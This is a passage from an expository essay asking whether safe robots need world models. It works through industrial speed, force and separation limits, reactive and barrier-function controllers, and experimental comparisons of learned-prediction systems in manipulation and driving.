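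A designers' model can pass the same test even if the robot makes no predictions when it acts. Engineers can test the speed cap from the earlier example by removing it, running the robot again and counting the spills.

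## Robots kept safe without predicting consequences

LeCun's version of the claim is wrong if engineers can build a safe, useful robot that makes no predictions before it moves. The most likely place to find one is a factory, where robot arms already work beside people under rules that limit their speed or force, or keep them a minimum distance from the nearest person.

### Limits on force, speed and distance

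The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, did not address robots that share a workspace with people (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a specification better known as ISO/TS 15066, added four methods for keeping people safe around such robots. The robot can stop and stay still while a person is in its workspace, or move only as a person guides it by hand. It can also slow down and stop as a person approaches (speed and separation monitoring), or touch people but never hard enough to injure them (power and force limiting). ISO's *Robotics*, the current standard for robot installations, incorporated this material in February 2025.

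Power and force limiting starts from what a body can tolerate. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers convert a limit on the energy of an impact into a limit on speed. If a body part behaves like a spring of stiffness k and can take a force F, it can absorb an energy of F²/2k. The energy of the impact is ½μv², where v is the closing speed and μ = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h) combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. Setting the two equal gives

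v_max = F/√(kμ).

Suppose a person's forearm can take 150 newtons and has a stiffness of 30,000 newtons per meter and an effective mass of 2 kilograms, while the robot's arm has an effective mass of 8 kilograms (all invented figures). Then the reduced mass μ is 1.6 kilograms and the speed limit is about 0.7 meters per second. The robot doesn't do this calculation. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) reports that safety assessors typically work out the forces before installation, and that engineers often apply the lowest permissible speed to the whole workspace.

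Separation monitoring aims to stop the arm before anyone can reach it. Bricher and Müller quote the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person walks before the arm has stopped, S_r is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C is a margin for a hand that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor responds, and the two Z terms are margins for errors in locating the person and the robot.

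Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 meters per second while the arm moves toward them at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person walks for the whole 0.4 seconds, so

- S_h = 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m
- S_r = 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
- S_s = ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m

and the arm must begin its stop when the person is 0.89 meters away, before margins. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses a simplified formula that groups the terms by time instead, and it gives the same answer: 2.6 × 0.1 + 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.89. (Bricher and Müller leave out the braking distance because their robot slows down near people and doesn't stop, so their figures are too short for a full stop.) The 2025 standard covers the separation distance in a binding annex.

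The specification's default speed of 1.6 meters per second applies to a person more than half a meter away whose speed no sensor measures. If someone runs at 2.5 meters per second, the arm will still be moving at about 0.4 meters per second when they meet. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimeters to the required distance. If the stop had to wait 810 milliseconds for the video-first variant of Fast-WAM, that distance would grow from 0.89 to 2.7 meters.

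The equipment can be simple. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer zone around the arm. The arm runs at full speed when both zones are clear, slows in proportion to distance when someone is in the outer zone, and stops when someone enters the inner one. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, note that an observer system outside the robot does the monitoring, so the arm could be running a fixed program or a VLA.

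Such an arm does useful work without making predictions before it moves. The case for its safety rests on a worst-case calculation rather than a count of injuries, so confidence in its safety is justified if the calculation's assumptions hold. One assumption is that stopping does no harm. Clara Vu of Veo Robotics, which sells separation monitoring, says in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* that the method treats every moving robot as hazardous and every stationary one as safe.

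A simple rule can also greatly reduce how much work a robot completes. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated arm for 15,000 seconds near recorded human movements. The arm completed 41 laps of its task with the standard separation rule, compared with 789 and 994 with two controllers that predicted how close the person would come while the arm was stopping. Those two controllers could also swerve, while the standard one had to stay on its path, so prediction wasn't the only difference. The faster of the two also missed 37% of the points it was supposed to reach. Still, a robot that takes six minutes over a 15-second lap could easily fall below the minimum task performance. The loss would be much smaller in a factory where people rarely come near the arm.

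### Brooks and the world as its own model

Factory rules depend on engineers who arrange the surroundings, but Rodney Brooks wanted robots that could manage without this. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that operated unsupervised in standard offices. Brooks built them from independent parts that ran in parallel, each linking sensing directly to movement. One part might stop the wheels whenever something is close ahead, while another steers toward open space. No part maintains a map for the others to use.

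Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. An internal copy of an office is wrong as soon as someone moves a chair, but a robot that keeps looking will find the chair where it is now. A robot that looks ten times a second and moves at 0.3 meters per second travels only 3 centimeters between looks.

A rule such as "stop when something is close ahead" partly answers the premise that nobody can list the situations in advance. It covers obstacles that nobody thought of, because the sensor measures the danger directly. A similar rule can work for the earlier example of the mug that rests against a chopping board with a knife on the far end. The robot could push the mug at 1 centimeter per second and stop as soon as anything else moves, instead of predicting what the push would do. With a reaction time of a tenth of a second, the board would slide about a millimeter, and the knife would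 almost certainly stay where it was. This fits the earlier theorem that an agent with only immediate goals need not encode any transition probabilities.

The method requires harm to develop gradually and visibly enough for the robot to stop in time, which is not the case when a glass cracks. Brooks's result is also evidence that his robots could keep going, but it does not measure how often they hit people or damaged things. He did not reject every kind of internal state. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later retrospective that shares his paper's title, quotes him as saying that critics often accused him of advocating "absolutely no representation".

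### A collision guard for navigation agents

The benchmark in *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested how much a simple reactive layer can add to a modern learned policy. Its agents follow written directions, such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table", through simulated buildings. An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 meters of its goal. The usual score doesn't count collisions, and the usual simulator setting lets an agent slide along any wall it hits.

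The VLN-SAFE benchmark counts contacts. Across six published agents and 1,839 routes, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included at least one contact. The agent that succeeded most often also had the highest share of successes with contact. Turning off sliding, so that a blocked agent stayed put, lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

Pham and colleagues then looked for signals that could warn of a collision within the next three moves. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen risky moment above a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Signals from the policy's own output, such as its uncertainty between options, scored between 0.30 and 0.67. The clearance visible in a depth image scored 0.76 to 0.83, and a record of where the agent had recently got stuck scored 0.86 to 0.98. That record can't warn of the first contact in a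 new place, but depth still scored 0.71 to 0.85 there. The policies' internal activity may contain information about collisions that their outputs don't show, but the researchers didn't examine it.

They used the two better signals to build a guard that needs no training. It works as follows:

1. If a forward step moves the agent less than 1 centimeter, the guard remembers the position and heading, and it blocks any later attempt to repeat the step (the stall veto).
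2. Before each forward step, the guard works out where the step would end. If the depth image shows an obstacle within 5 centimeters of the agent's body there, it blocks the step (the depth veto).
3. After a veto, it looks for the smallest turn that leads to a clear path, takes one step that way and returns control to the policy.

The guard lets some steps through after repeated depth vetoes so that the agent doesn't get trapped. With sliding off, the guard cut collision steps by 62% to 98% across five agents and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 points, while choosing 8% to 20% of the moves. With sliding on, it cut collision steps by 58% to 88% in the four agents tested and left their success rates almost unchanged.

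The researchers also removed parts of the guard from one agent, ETP-R1, with sliding off.

| Guard | Success | Success without any contact | Collision steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 |
| Stall veto only | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 |
| Depth veto only | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| Both vetoes | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 |
| Both, with a perfect map of the obstacles | 62.6% | 61.3% | 0.2 |

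The stall veto predicts only that what failed before will fail again. It removed three-quarters of the collision steps but didn't increase the share of runs without contact, because it can prevent a collision only after an earlier one has happened. As Pham and colleagues describe it, even this version seems to use the depth image to choose its escape turn. The depth veto did increase the share of contact-free runs. It calculates where the agent's body would be after the step, and the escape turn compares several headings in the same way. The full guard therefore uses a tiny world model that covers only the agent's next position or two and the surfaces it can see. VLN-SAFE is good evidence that a robot can avoid many collisions without a learned world model, but weaker evidence that it can do so without any prediction.

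The guarded agents weren't safe either. Almost a third of ETP-R1's successful runs with the full guard still included a contact. The benchmark records a contact whenever the simulator cuts a movement short at the edge of the permitted floor area, so brushing a wall slowly counts the same as hitting it hard. The simulations include no people or other moving objects, and the researchers haven't tried the guard on a physical robot.

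### Barrier functions and safety critics

Engineers who want a guarantee often use a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. Parma and colleagues give the standard form. If the state changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u when the controller applies the action u, the controller may choose only actions for which

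L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, only slowly when it is close, and not at all at the boundary. If the robot starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition, it never leaves that set.

For the mug, let h = d − 5, so keeping h at or above zero keeps the mug's center at least 5 centimeters from the table's edge. When the arm pushes at speed u, the distance d shrinks at the same speed. With α(h) = h per second, the condition becomes u ≤ d − 5. The arm may push at up to 25 centimeters per second when d is 30, but only up to 1 centimeter per second when d is 6, so the mug can approach the 5-centimeter line without crossing it.

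The guarantee uses a dynamics model, namely that the mug moves exactly as fast as the arm. A mug lying on its side can roll on after the arm stops, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Nor does it apply to the knife on the chopping board, because h doesn't mention the knife. Because the controller uses the dynamics to rule out some actions and permit others, a barrier function is a small consulted model and no counterexample to LeCun. (Predictive safety filters look several steps further ahead.)

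Parma and colleagues' results illustrate how a guarantee depends on its model. Their barrier is the smallest predicted distance between the person and the arm during a stop, minus a 25-centimeter margin. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant. In tests on a real arm, the barrier value went negative when the person moved quickly toward the arm. Sometimes the arm was still moving toward the person then, because it couldn't reverse fast enough. It braked or backed away each time, and the researchers suggest using a larger margin.

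A safety critic can approximate the same behavior without a dynamics model. Let Q(s, a) be the probability that someone eventually gets hurt if the robot takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. After each training step, the learner moves Q(s, a) a little toward a target. The target is 1 if the step hurt someone. Otherwise it is γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

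Suppose that in 30% of the training runs where a mug stands close to the edge, someone knocks it off and gets burned. The situation with the mug near the edge then gets a score of about 0.3. A push that leaves the mug there gets nearly the same score, because training moves the push's score toward the score of the situation that follows. When the robot later considers this push, it rejects it based on the stored score, without representing the mug's new position.

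A critic can work without a dynamics model at run time because it takes the action as an input and has learned the effects of actions during training. A barrier function's value describes only the situation, so the controller needs a model to work out which actions would lower it. For complicated tasks, a critic therefore comes closer than a barrier function to a counterexample to the claim that safe robots need world models. But it comes with no proof of safety, so engineers have to test how often it is wrong. Like Cosmos Policy's value score, it may also rank the available actions badly.

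Training is also difficult. If one quick lift in 1,000 burns someone, the learner needs about 100,000 lifts to see 100 burns. A robot can learn about walls by bumping into them, but nobody would let it learn about burns by burning people, so engineers use a simulator, which contains a model of what the lifts do. Pham and colleagues mention model-free shields, which also work without a dynamics model, but note that many runtime safety methods need some combination of a precise safety specification, an estimate of the state, a dynamics model and calibrated uncertainty. These may not be available from a policy that follows spoken or written instructions in an unfamiliar building.

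### Whether the model has only moved

A defender of the claim can reply, as with the lookup-table robot, that someone else made the predictions earlier. The engineers who chose 0.89 meters knew how fast people walk and how quickly the arm brakes, and the critic learned from a simulator.

The reply is largely true. Suppose a factory fits the arm with a heavier gripper, and braking now takes 0.5 seconds. The required distance rises to 1.31 meters, but the scanner still stops the arm at 0.89 meters. The scanner cannot detect the problem, so someone who understands the calculation has to redo it.

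But as before, this supports the designers' version of the claim, not LeCun's. The designers' version gives a company no reason to choose a WAM over a VLA guarded by a laser scanner. Engineers can build an arm with a laser scanner, unlike the lookup-table robot, so the arm is also evidence against the claim that safe robots need world models in practice, at least for tasks in a controlled workspace.

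A bolder reply is that the rule itself is a compressed world model. One can test this by trying to recover the model from the robot's behavior. If the robot always stops at 0.89 meters, its designers may have assumed a person walking at 1.6 meters per second and 0.3 seconds of braking, or 1.2 meters per second and 0.39 seconds. The robot behaves identically in both cases, so an observer can't tell which they assumed. If an arm instead continuously adjusts its speed to the distance using the standard formula, an observer can calculate the assumed braking rate from its speed at three different distances.

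A graded rule can encode a little about the arm's own braking, but it encodes nothing about mugs, oil or knives, and it couldn't predict the outcome of any movement the engineers hadn't considered. Calling it a world model would preserve the claim that safe robots need one, but only by weakening the term so much that a thermostat would also have one. Brooks made a related objection in 1991, when he wrote that his robots contain just a collection of competing behaviors and that only an observer attributes a central representation to them.

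The reply is right that if the engineers have the knowledge and the robot doesn't, the robot is safe only in situations where they could work out the consequences beforehand.

### Where these methods stop working

ISO's 2025 standard for robot installations doesn't apply to household products, places open to the public or workplaces where anyone but working adults has access. It also doesn't cover the hazards of dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. According to its introduction, robot applications vary too much for anyone to list all their significant hazards. A kitchen robot that carries hot oil near a child falls outside the standard because of where it works, who is nearby and what it carries.

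Separation monitoring would work badly in a small kitchen, where the cook may spend most of the evening within 0.89 meters of the stove and the robot would hardly ever move. If it did move while carrying a pan of hot oil, its protective stop could cause an accident. An arm that brakes from 1.0 meter per second in 0.3 seconds slows at 3.3 meters per second squared, about a third of the acceleration of gravity. This would tilt the oil's surface by roughly 19 degrees and, in a pan 30 centimeters wide, raise the oil at the front by about 5 centimeters. If the pan is fairly full, the stop would spill hot oil toward the person it is meant to protect. A better rule would make the arm brake gently when the pan is full, but someone has to foresee the problem, and each new kind of load may need another rule.

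Fragile objects cause a similar problem for force limits. ISO/TS 15066 bases its limits on how much force parts of the human body can tolerate, but a push that is harmless to a forearm can break a wine glass. A limit low enough for the glass would leave the robot unable to lift a pan. The robot has to recognize what it is touching and adjust its grip, which a fixed limit can't do. A critic could learn to do this from enough examples of broken glasses.

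Delayed harm is the hardest case for a reactive robot. In the earlier example of the broken mug and the barefoot child, no sensor registers danger to a person at the moment of the push. A critic can include such harm in its score, but the discount factor can make its contribution negligible. If the robot takes ten steps a second and γ is 0.99, an injury certain to happen a minute later adds only 0.99^600, or about 0.002, to the score of the push. A robot that refuses only pushes scoring above 0.1 would go ahead. Engineers can raise γ to 0.9999, which brings the score to 0.94, but then training runs have to last long enough for the child to arrive. A planner with a world model faces a similar problem, because it has to look a minute ahead and predict that a child who isn't in view will come into the kitchen.

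## What experiments have measured so far

Nobody has yet run the direct test, in which two matched robots differ only in whether they predict consequences before acting. The closest experiments compare a new system with older ones, and the systems usually differ in several ways besides the world model.

Experimental results can bear on three separate claims about world models. A world model is useful if a robot does less harm with it than without it, sufficient if every robot that has one is safe, and necessary if no robot can do its job safely without one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a robot counts as safe if it causes at most 10 injuries per 10,000 trips, and two robots that can both do the job differ only in whether they consult a world model.

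| Injuries per 10,000 trips without the model | With the model | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | The model is useful. Whether it is necessary remains open, because a better robot without one might stay under the bound. |
| 5 | 1 | The model is useful but not necessary. |
| 100 | 50 | The model is useful but not sufficient. |
| 5 | 100 | The model is not necessary, and this one does harm. A better one might not. |

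A single safe robot without a world model can refute the claim that safe robots need one. Finding that a robot with a world model is safer than one without it can't establish the claim, because the second robot may just be poorly designed in other ways.

### Forecasts for a driving agent

The experiment that comes closest to switching prediction on and off involves simulated cars. In *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) used Jev, a commercial model that takes text as input and returns a probability for each answer in a fixed set. Every half second, Jev chose one of five actions for a car: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

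In one version, Jev read a description of the scene, including positions and speeds, and had to work out the rest. In the other, it received a forecast for each action:

1. A small language model predicts how up to nine vehicles would move over the next two seconds.
2. Ordinary code checks the predicted paths for collisions. It also calculates the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their current speeds.
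3. The code labels the action a collision if the paths meet, or a danger if the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds.
4. Jev chooses an action, with instructions to avoid both labels whenever a safe action exists.

Two other versions replaced the learned forecast. One assumed that ordinary vehicles keep their current speed and heading. The other used a copy of the simulator, so its forecast included how the surrounding drivers would react. Each figure below comes from 500 runs.

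| Forecast | Collisions when merging | Merging task completed | Collisions in replayed highway traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Constant velocity | 2.8% | 94.4% | 1.8% |
| Learned world model | 2.4% | 97.6% | 2.8% |
| Copy of the simulator | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0.0% |

The forecasts clearly helped this driver, and the cars didn't avoid collisions by not merging. But the learned model did no better than constant velocity. It had 12 collisions against 14 for constant velocity in the merging runs, and 14 against 9 in replayed traffic. A constant-velocity forecast is also a consulted model, since the car uses it to compare actions before choosing one, but engineers can write it in a few lines of code. The collision counts are therefore evidence for using forecasts, but not for learning the model from data.

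The learned model should have an advantage over the constant-velocity forecast at roundabouts, because cars there keep turning. On test data, the learned model missed 7.5% of the dangerous actions, while the constant-velocity forecast missed 29%. It also wrongly flagged 1.1% of the safe actions, compared with 13%. Yet there were no collisions in 150 runs with each forecast. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 2%, so the experiment may have been too small to show a difference.

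When a passenger asked the car to stop on a roundabout, it took 8.3 seconds with the less accurate constant-velocity forecast, compared with 2.2 seconds with the learned model. The car was slower because, in 87% of decisions, the constant-velocity forecast wrongly predicted that slowing down was likely to cause a rear-end collision. That delay could be serious if the reason for stopping were a child in the road.

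The drop from 26.0% to 2.4% probably overstates what prediction contributed. Along with the forecast, Jev got arithmetic done by code, explicit danger labels, a rule about those labels and information about the other automated car's target speed. Nobody had trained Jev to drive, and a policy trained on millions of merges might do much better without a forecast. Jev might too, if code gave it the current gaps and closing speeds in words.

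Reasoning in text did not make up for the lack of a learned forecast. An older driving agent that uses GPT-4o-mini to reason in text before each decision collided in 33.7% of its runs on 30 of the 50 merging scenes. GPT-4o-mini with the learned forecast collided in 2.2% of runs on all 50 scenes, although it did not follow most requests to stop.

A collision rate of 2.4% is also far from safe. It amounts to one collision in about 42 runs, and no run lasted longer than ten seconds. In eight of the 12 collisions, a car was trapped near the end of the ramp, and the model had labeled every available action dangerous for several steps. A two-second forecast could detect the trap, but too late for the car to avoid it. The cars also received exact positions from the simulator, so the experiment left out the errors that cameras introduce.

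### A learned forecast and a fixed shield

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines a learned world model with a shield, a safety filter made of fixed checks. A VLA and other planners propose up to 16 movements. The world model predicts a compressed description of the scene up to two seconds ahead, and other networks estimate the chance of progress, collision, getting stuck or failure. The shield rejects any movement that would hit a mapped obstacle, exceed a joint limit or leave the robot unable to brake in time. The robot makes the best-scoring movement that remains.

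The researchers tested the system on only one kind of robot, a simulated single arm. They used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten tasks from the benchmark used for Fast-WAM, and ran 600 episodes for each version.

| Version | Task success | Collisions | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With a simple one-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% |
| With the full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
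| With learned prediction, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

Learned prediction halved the collision rate, and the shield reduced it by more than three-quarters. Adding learned prediction to the shield lowered the rate from 4% to 3%, or from about 24 collisions to 18. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in three if the two versions were equally safe. The rise in task success from 55% to 62% is more convincing evidence that adding prediction helped, and the robot also got stuck about half as often. On these tasks, learned prediction mainly helped a shielded robot complete its work.

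The shield relies on prediction, because it simulates the arm's movement before allowing it. Its model of the arm was built by engineers rather than learned in training. As in the driving experiment, a simple hand-written model provided most or all of the reduction in collisions, but 4% of episodes still ended in one. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the shield's guarantee covers only hazards in its map and its model of the robot. It doesn't cover, for example, a person who steps in after the check.

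The experiment also tested how well the learned model could predict collisions. The model had an 88% chance of ranking a randomly chosen collision case as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, and a version that didn't receive the planned action still had an 84% chance. The model was therefore mostly recognizing dangerous situations rather than telling safer movements from riskier ones, which a planner needs to do.

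The paper's preferred safety measure, the share of collisions missed, is hard to interpret. The researchers say they set every detector to catch 90% of collisions on validation data. A detector that guesses at random should then miss about 10% of collisions on new data, but they report that the random detector missed 88%. The collision counts in the table don't depend on this measure.

The learned world model's speed limits what it can prevent. On the robot's own computer, a typical decision with the model takes 590 milliseconds, while the shield needs 14. An arm moving at half a meter per second travels about 30 centimeters in 590 milliseconds and less than 1 centimeter in 14. The system therefore never waits for the world model, and if the model's ranking arrives too late, the robot relies on the shield alone.

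### Practicing inside a world model

Engineers can also use a world model to make a robot safer and then remove it. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a method that trains a VLA inside a video world model, so the robot can make its mistakes in imagined scenes:

1. The VLA proposes 16 ways to carry out an instruction, and the world model generates video of what would follow from each.
2. One network scores the predicted video for task success, and another estimates the chance that the arm touches an obstacle.
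3. Training makes sequences with high success and low contact more likely. The weight on contact rises whenever predicted contact exceeds a set budget.

Once trained, the VLA acts without the video model. It resembles the safety critic that learns in a simulator, except that its simulator, the video model, is a trained network.

The tests used SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that adds obstacles to LIBERO's tasks. Level I places obstacles close to the target object. Level II places them farther away but in the arm's path, and none of the methods was trained on those layouts. "Safe success" means completing the task without hitting an obstacle. The table also gives the share of successful runs that included a collision, which can be calculated from the other two figures.

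| Method | Level I success | Level I safe success | Successes with a collision | Level II success | Level II safe success | Successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% | 52.1% | 43.4% | 17% |
| AEGIS (barrier function while acting) | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% | 33.1% | 30.5% | 8% |
| SafeVLA (contact penalty, no world model) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 12% |
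| WMPO (world model, no contact penalty) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26% | 55.8% | 46.1% | 17% |
| SafeDojo (world model and contact penalty) | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% | 57.0% | 49.6% | 13% |

SafeDojo beat SafeVLA by 8.25 percentage points in safe success on Level I. With both methods, 17% of successful runs included a collision, so SafeDojo gained by completing more tasks. These figures leave out collisions in failed runs. On the unfamiliar layouts of Level II, SafeDojo's lead shrank to an eighth of a percentage point. If world models were especially valuable in new situations, as the structural argument suggests, the lead should have grown.

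The contact penalty seems to matter more than the world model for keeping runs free of collisions. WMPO's successful runs included a collision about as often as those of plain imitation, while SafeVLA, which has no world model, had collisions in a smaller share of its successful runs. AEGIS had the smallest share, but it completed only a third of its tasks.

The network that estimates contact uses the proposed movements and the world model's representation of the current scene, much like a safety critic, but not the predicted future. On one task, the researchers also gave their scoring networks the predicted future. Safe success rose from 48% to 50%, while task success fell from 60% to 58%. The researchers suspect that prediction errors added noise.

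On the same task, safe success was 38% when the initial weight on contact was 0.1, 58% when it was 0.2 (the value *SafeDojo* uses) and 26% when it was 0.6. This spread is several times the method's lead over SafeVLA, so a comparison could easily mislead if one method were tuned more carefully than the other.

The clearest advantage of this approach is that it requires fewer real accidents. The researchers trained the world model and the contact network on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions, and needed no unsafe data from a physical robot. On a real arm, SafeDojo had the highest average safe success over five tasks, at 70%, but the researchers urge caution because they ran few trials.

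### Learning under a cost limit

Older research on safe learning compares agents with and without world models more directly. Many of these comparisons use Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks. Agents with different bodies earn reward for reaching goals, pushing objects or pressing buttons, and incur a penalty for each safety violation. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) compared seven methods on seven of these tasks.

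The paper's own method, SPOWL, learns a world model and a policy. It uses the model to plan three steps ahead, but follows the plan only if the planned action scores at least as well as the policy's on learned estimates of both reward and safety. SafeDreamer, an earlier method, also plans with a world model under a limit on cost. TD-MPC2 plans with a world model but doesn't account for cost. PPO-Lagrangian and CVPO learn without a world model and are designed to keep cost below 25 per episode. Each table cell shows reward, then cost, after 5 million training steps.

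| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL | PPO-Lagrangian | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 15.3 / 22.9 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 4.4 / 24.2 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 10.1 / 53.6 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 0 / 21.8 | 0 / 0 |
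| AntGoal1 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 5.1 / 23.6 | 4.3 / 41.5 |

TD-MPC2 illustrates that a world model isn't sufficient for safety. It earned the most reward on every task but had by far the highest costs on most of them. SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2's world model but also learns to predict costs, and it reduced the cost on PointGoal1 from 52.3 to 1.5 while losing almost no reward.

SPOWL's results are also the strongest evidence here that world models are useful for safety. Among the methods that take cost into account, it earned the most reward on six of the seven tasks and practically tied for the most on PointButton1, with low costs throughout. SafeDreamer's costs were often close to zero, but it earned almost no reward on the button, Doggo and ant tasks. On those tasks, like the motionless robot, it would fall short of any reasonable minimum for task performance.

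In Latyshev and colleagues' table, every model-free method ended with a reward of zero on DoggoGoal1, although they write that model-free methods successfully learned both DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1 while SafeDreamer stagnated. On AntGoal1, two of the model-free methods earned rewards of about 4 to 5, with safety costs of 24 to 42, while SPOWL earned 38.9. SafeDreamer failed on AntGoal1 partly because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and this task can end sooner, so its failure there isn't evidence against world models in general.

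The comparison has other problems. The model-free methods in the table had a cost limit of 25, so their costs of about 20 to 25 partly reflect that limit, whereas SPOWL's target was almost zero. With a limit of 2, PPO-Lagrangian still incurred a cost of 13.5 on PointGoal1 and earned less reward. Training also stopped at 5 million steps, which favors methods that learn quickly. Faster learning is a real advantage that world models are supposed to provide, but the model-free methods might have caught up with more training.

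A comparison within SPOWL comes closer to isolating the effect of consulting a world model. The researchers tested the agent with planning only, the policy only, and both. Planning helped most when the agent had to push an object, because looking ahead kept it from leaving the object in an awkward place. With the Doggo body, which is harder to control, the policy alone learned faster, and planning caught up only near the end of training. The combination did best overall, with more than 60% of its actions coming from plans. The policy-only version still learned with the help of the world model, so its results show what a robot can do without consulting a model, but not what it could do if it had never had one.

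None of these agents learned safely. On PointGoal1, SPOWL's average cost during training was 0.0133 per step, or about 66,000 over 5 million steps, compared with about 180,000 for PPO-Lagrangian. The world model prevented most of the harm that PPO-Lagrangian did, but the remaining harm would still be unacceptable for a robot learning in a kitchen.

### Collision rates on recorded drives

Research on self-driving cars often reports collision rates, but many of these are calculated from recorded scenes, without the software driving a car. The software plans a path for a scene, and the researchers check whether that path would overlap another road user in the recording. Other drivers can't react to the plan, and the software's mistakes don't affect the situations it faces next.

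*Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test VLA-World. The system predicts where the car will be in half a second and generates an image of how the road will look from there. It then reasons about that image in text and revises its path for the next three seconds. The table shows average collision rates on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Some systems also received data about the car's own motion, such as its speed.

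| System | Generates a future image | Collisions without extra motion data | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive | No | 0.94% | 0.30% |
| FSDrive | Yes | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| VLA-World | Yes | 0.10% | 0.08% |

The systems that generate an image have lower collision rates, but they also differ from OmniDrive in their underlying networks and training. Extra motion data alone cut OmniDrive's rate by two-thirds, so other differences between systems can easily matter as much as prediction. RDA-Driver, which focuses on aligning a language model's reasoning with its driving decisions, matched FSDrive's 0.10% when it had the motion data.

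Wang, Tang and colleagues also tested VLA-World with parts removed. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path rose from 0.30 to 0.68 meters without the generated image, and to 0.85 meters without the reasoning step. Both steps help the system drive like the human in the recording, but the researchers don't report collisions for these versions. Distance from the human's path doesn't determine whether a path is safe, since a path half a meter away can be safe while one ten centimeters away touches a cyclist.

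*WorldVLM* (Englmeier, Winter and Flohr, 2026) adds a language model to LAW, a world model for driving. The language model uses its view of the road to give LAW a direction and speed to follow. The combined system had a collision rate of 0.48% at three seconds, compared with 0.44% for LAW alone. The result is mildly disappointing for adding language models to world models, but it doesn't test whether a car needs a world model, because both systems have one.

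The experiment does help judge small differences in these rates. The researchers tested a version of LAW in which the inputs for the language model's commands were all zeros. This change should barely matter, and on the usual split of the data, the collision rate rose only slightly, from 0.44% to 0.49%. On a smaller split, however, it fell from 1.0% to 0.51%. If such a change can roughly halve the rate, the gap between VLA-World's 0.08% and FSDrive's 0.10% is too small to interpret.

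In another test, Englmeier and colleagues gave LAW the direction and speed that the human driver later chose. The collision rate at three seconds fell to 0.10%. These commands came from a path the driver had already driven safely, so the improvement mostly reflects the driver's foresight.

### Failed grasps that look like successes

All these systems depend on predictions that can be dangerously wrong. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes WorldOracle, a benchmark by researchers from Princeton, UT Austin, Toronto, NVIDIA and AgiBot. The researchers gave seven leading world models a real starting scene and the robot's real movements, then compared the generated video with what happened. In one case, the arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but the generated video showed the gripper lifting it.

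All seven models made errors of this kind. They followed the arm well but lost track of the objects it touched. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, for example, scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and only 45.4 for the object. Errors also built up over time. Cosmos 3's score for matching the real video fell from 53.99 over the first 30 seconds to 26.60 over complete sequences.

O'Shei attributes the false successes to demonstration data, in which a gripper that closes near an object nearly always picks it up. This bias is more serious than random error because the model is most likely to be wrong when something has gone wrong. A kitchen robot with this bias could miss the handle of a pan of oil, predict that it has a firm grip, and knock the pan over as it swings its arm toward the back burner.

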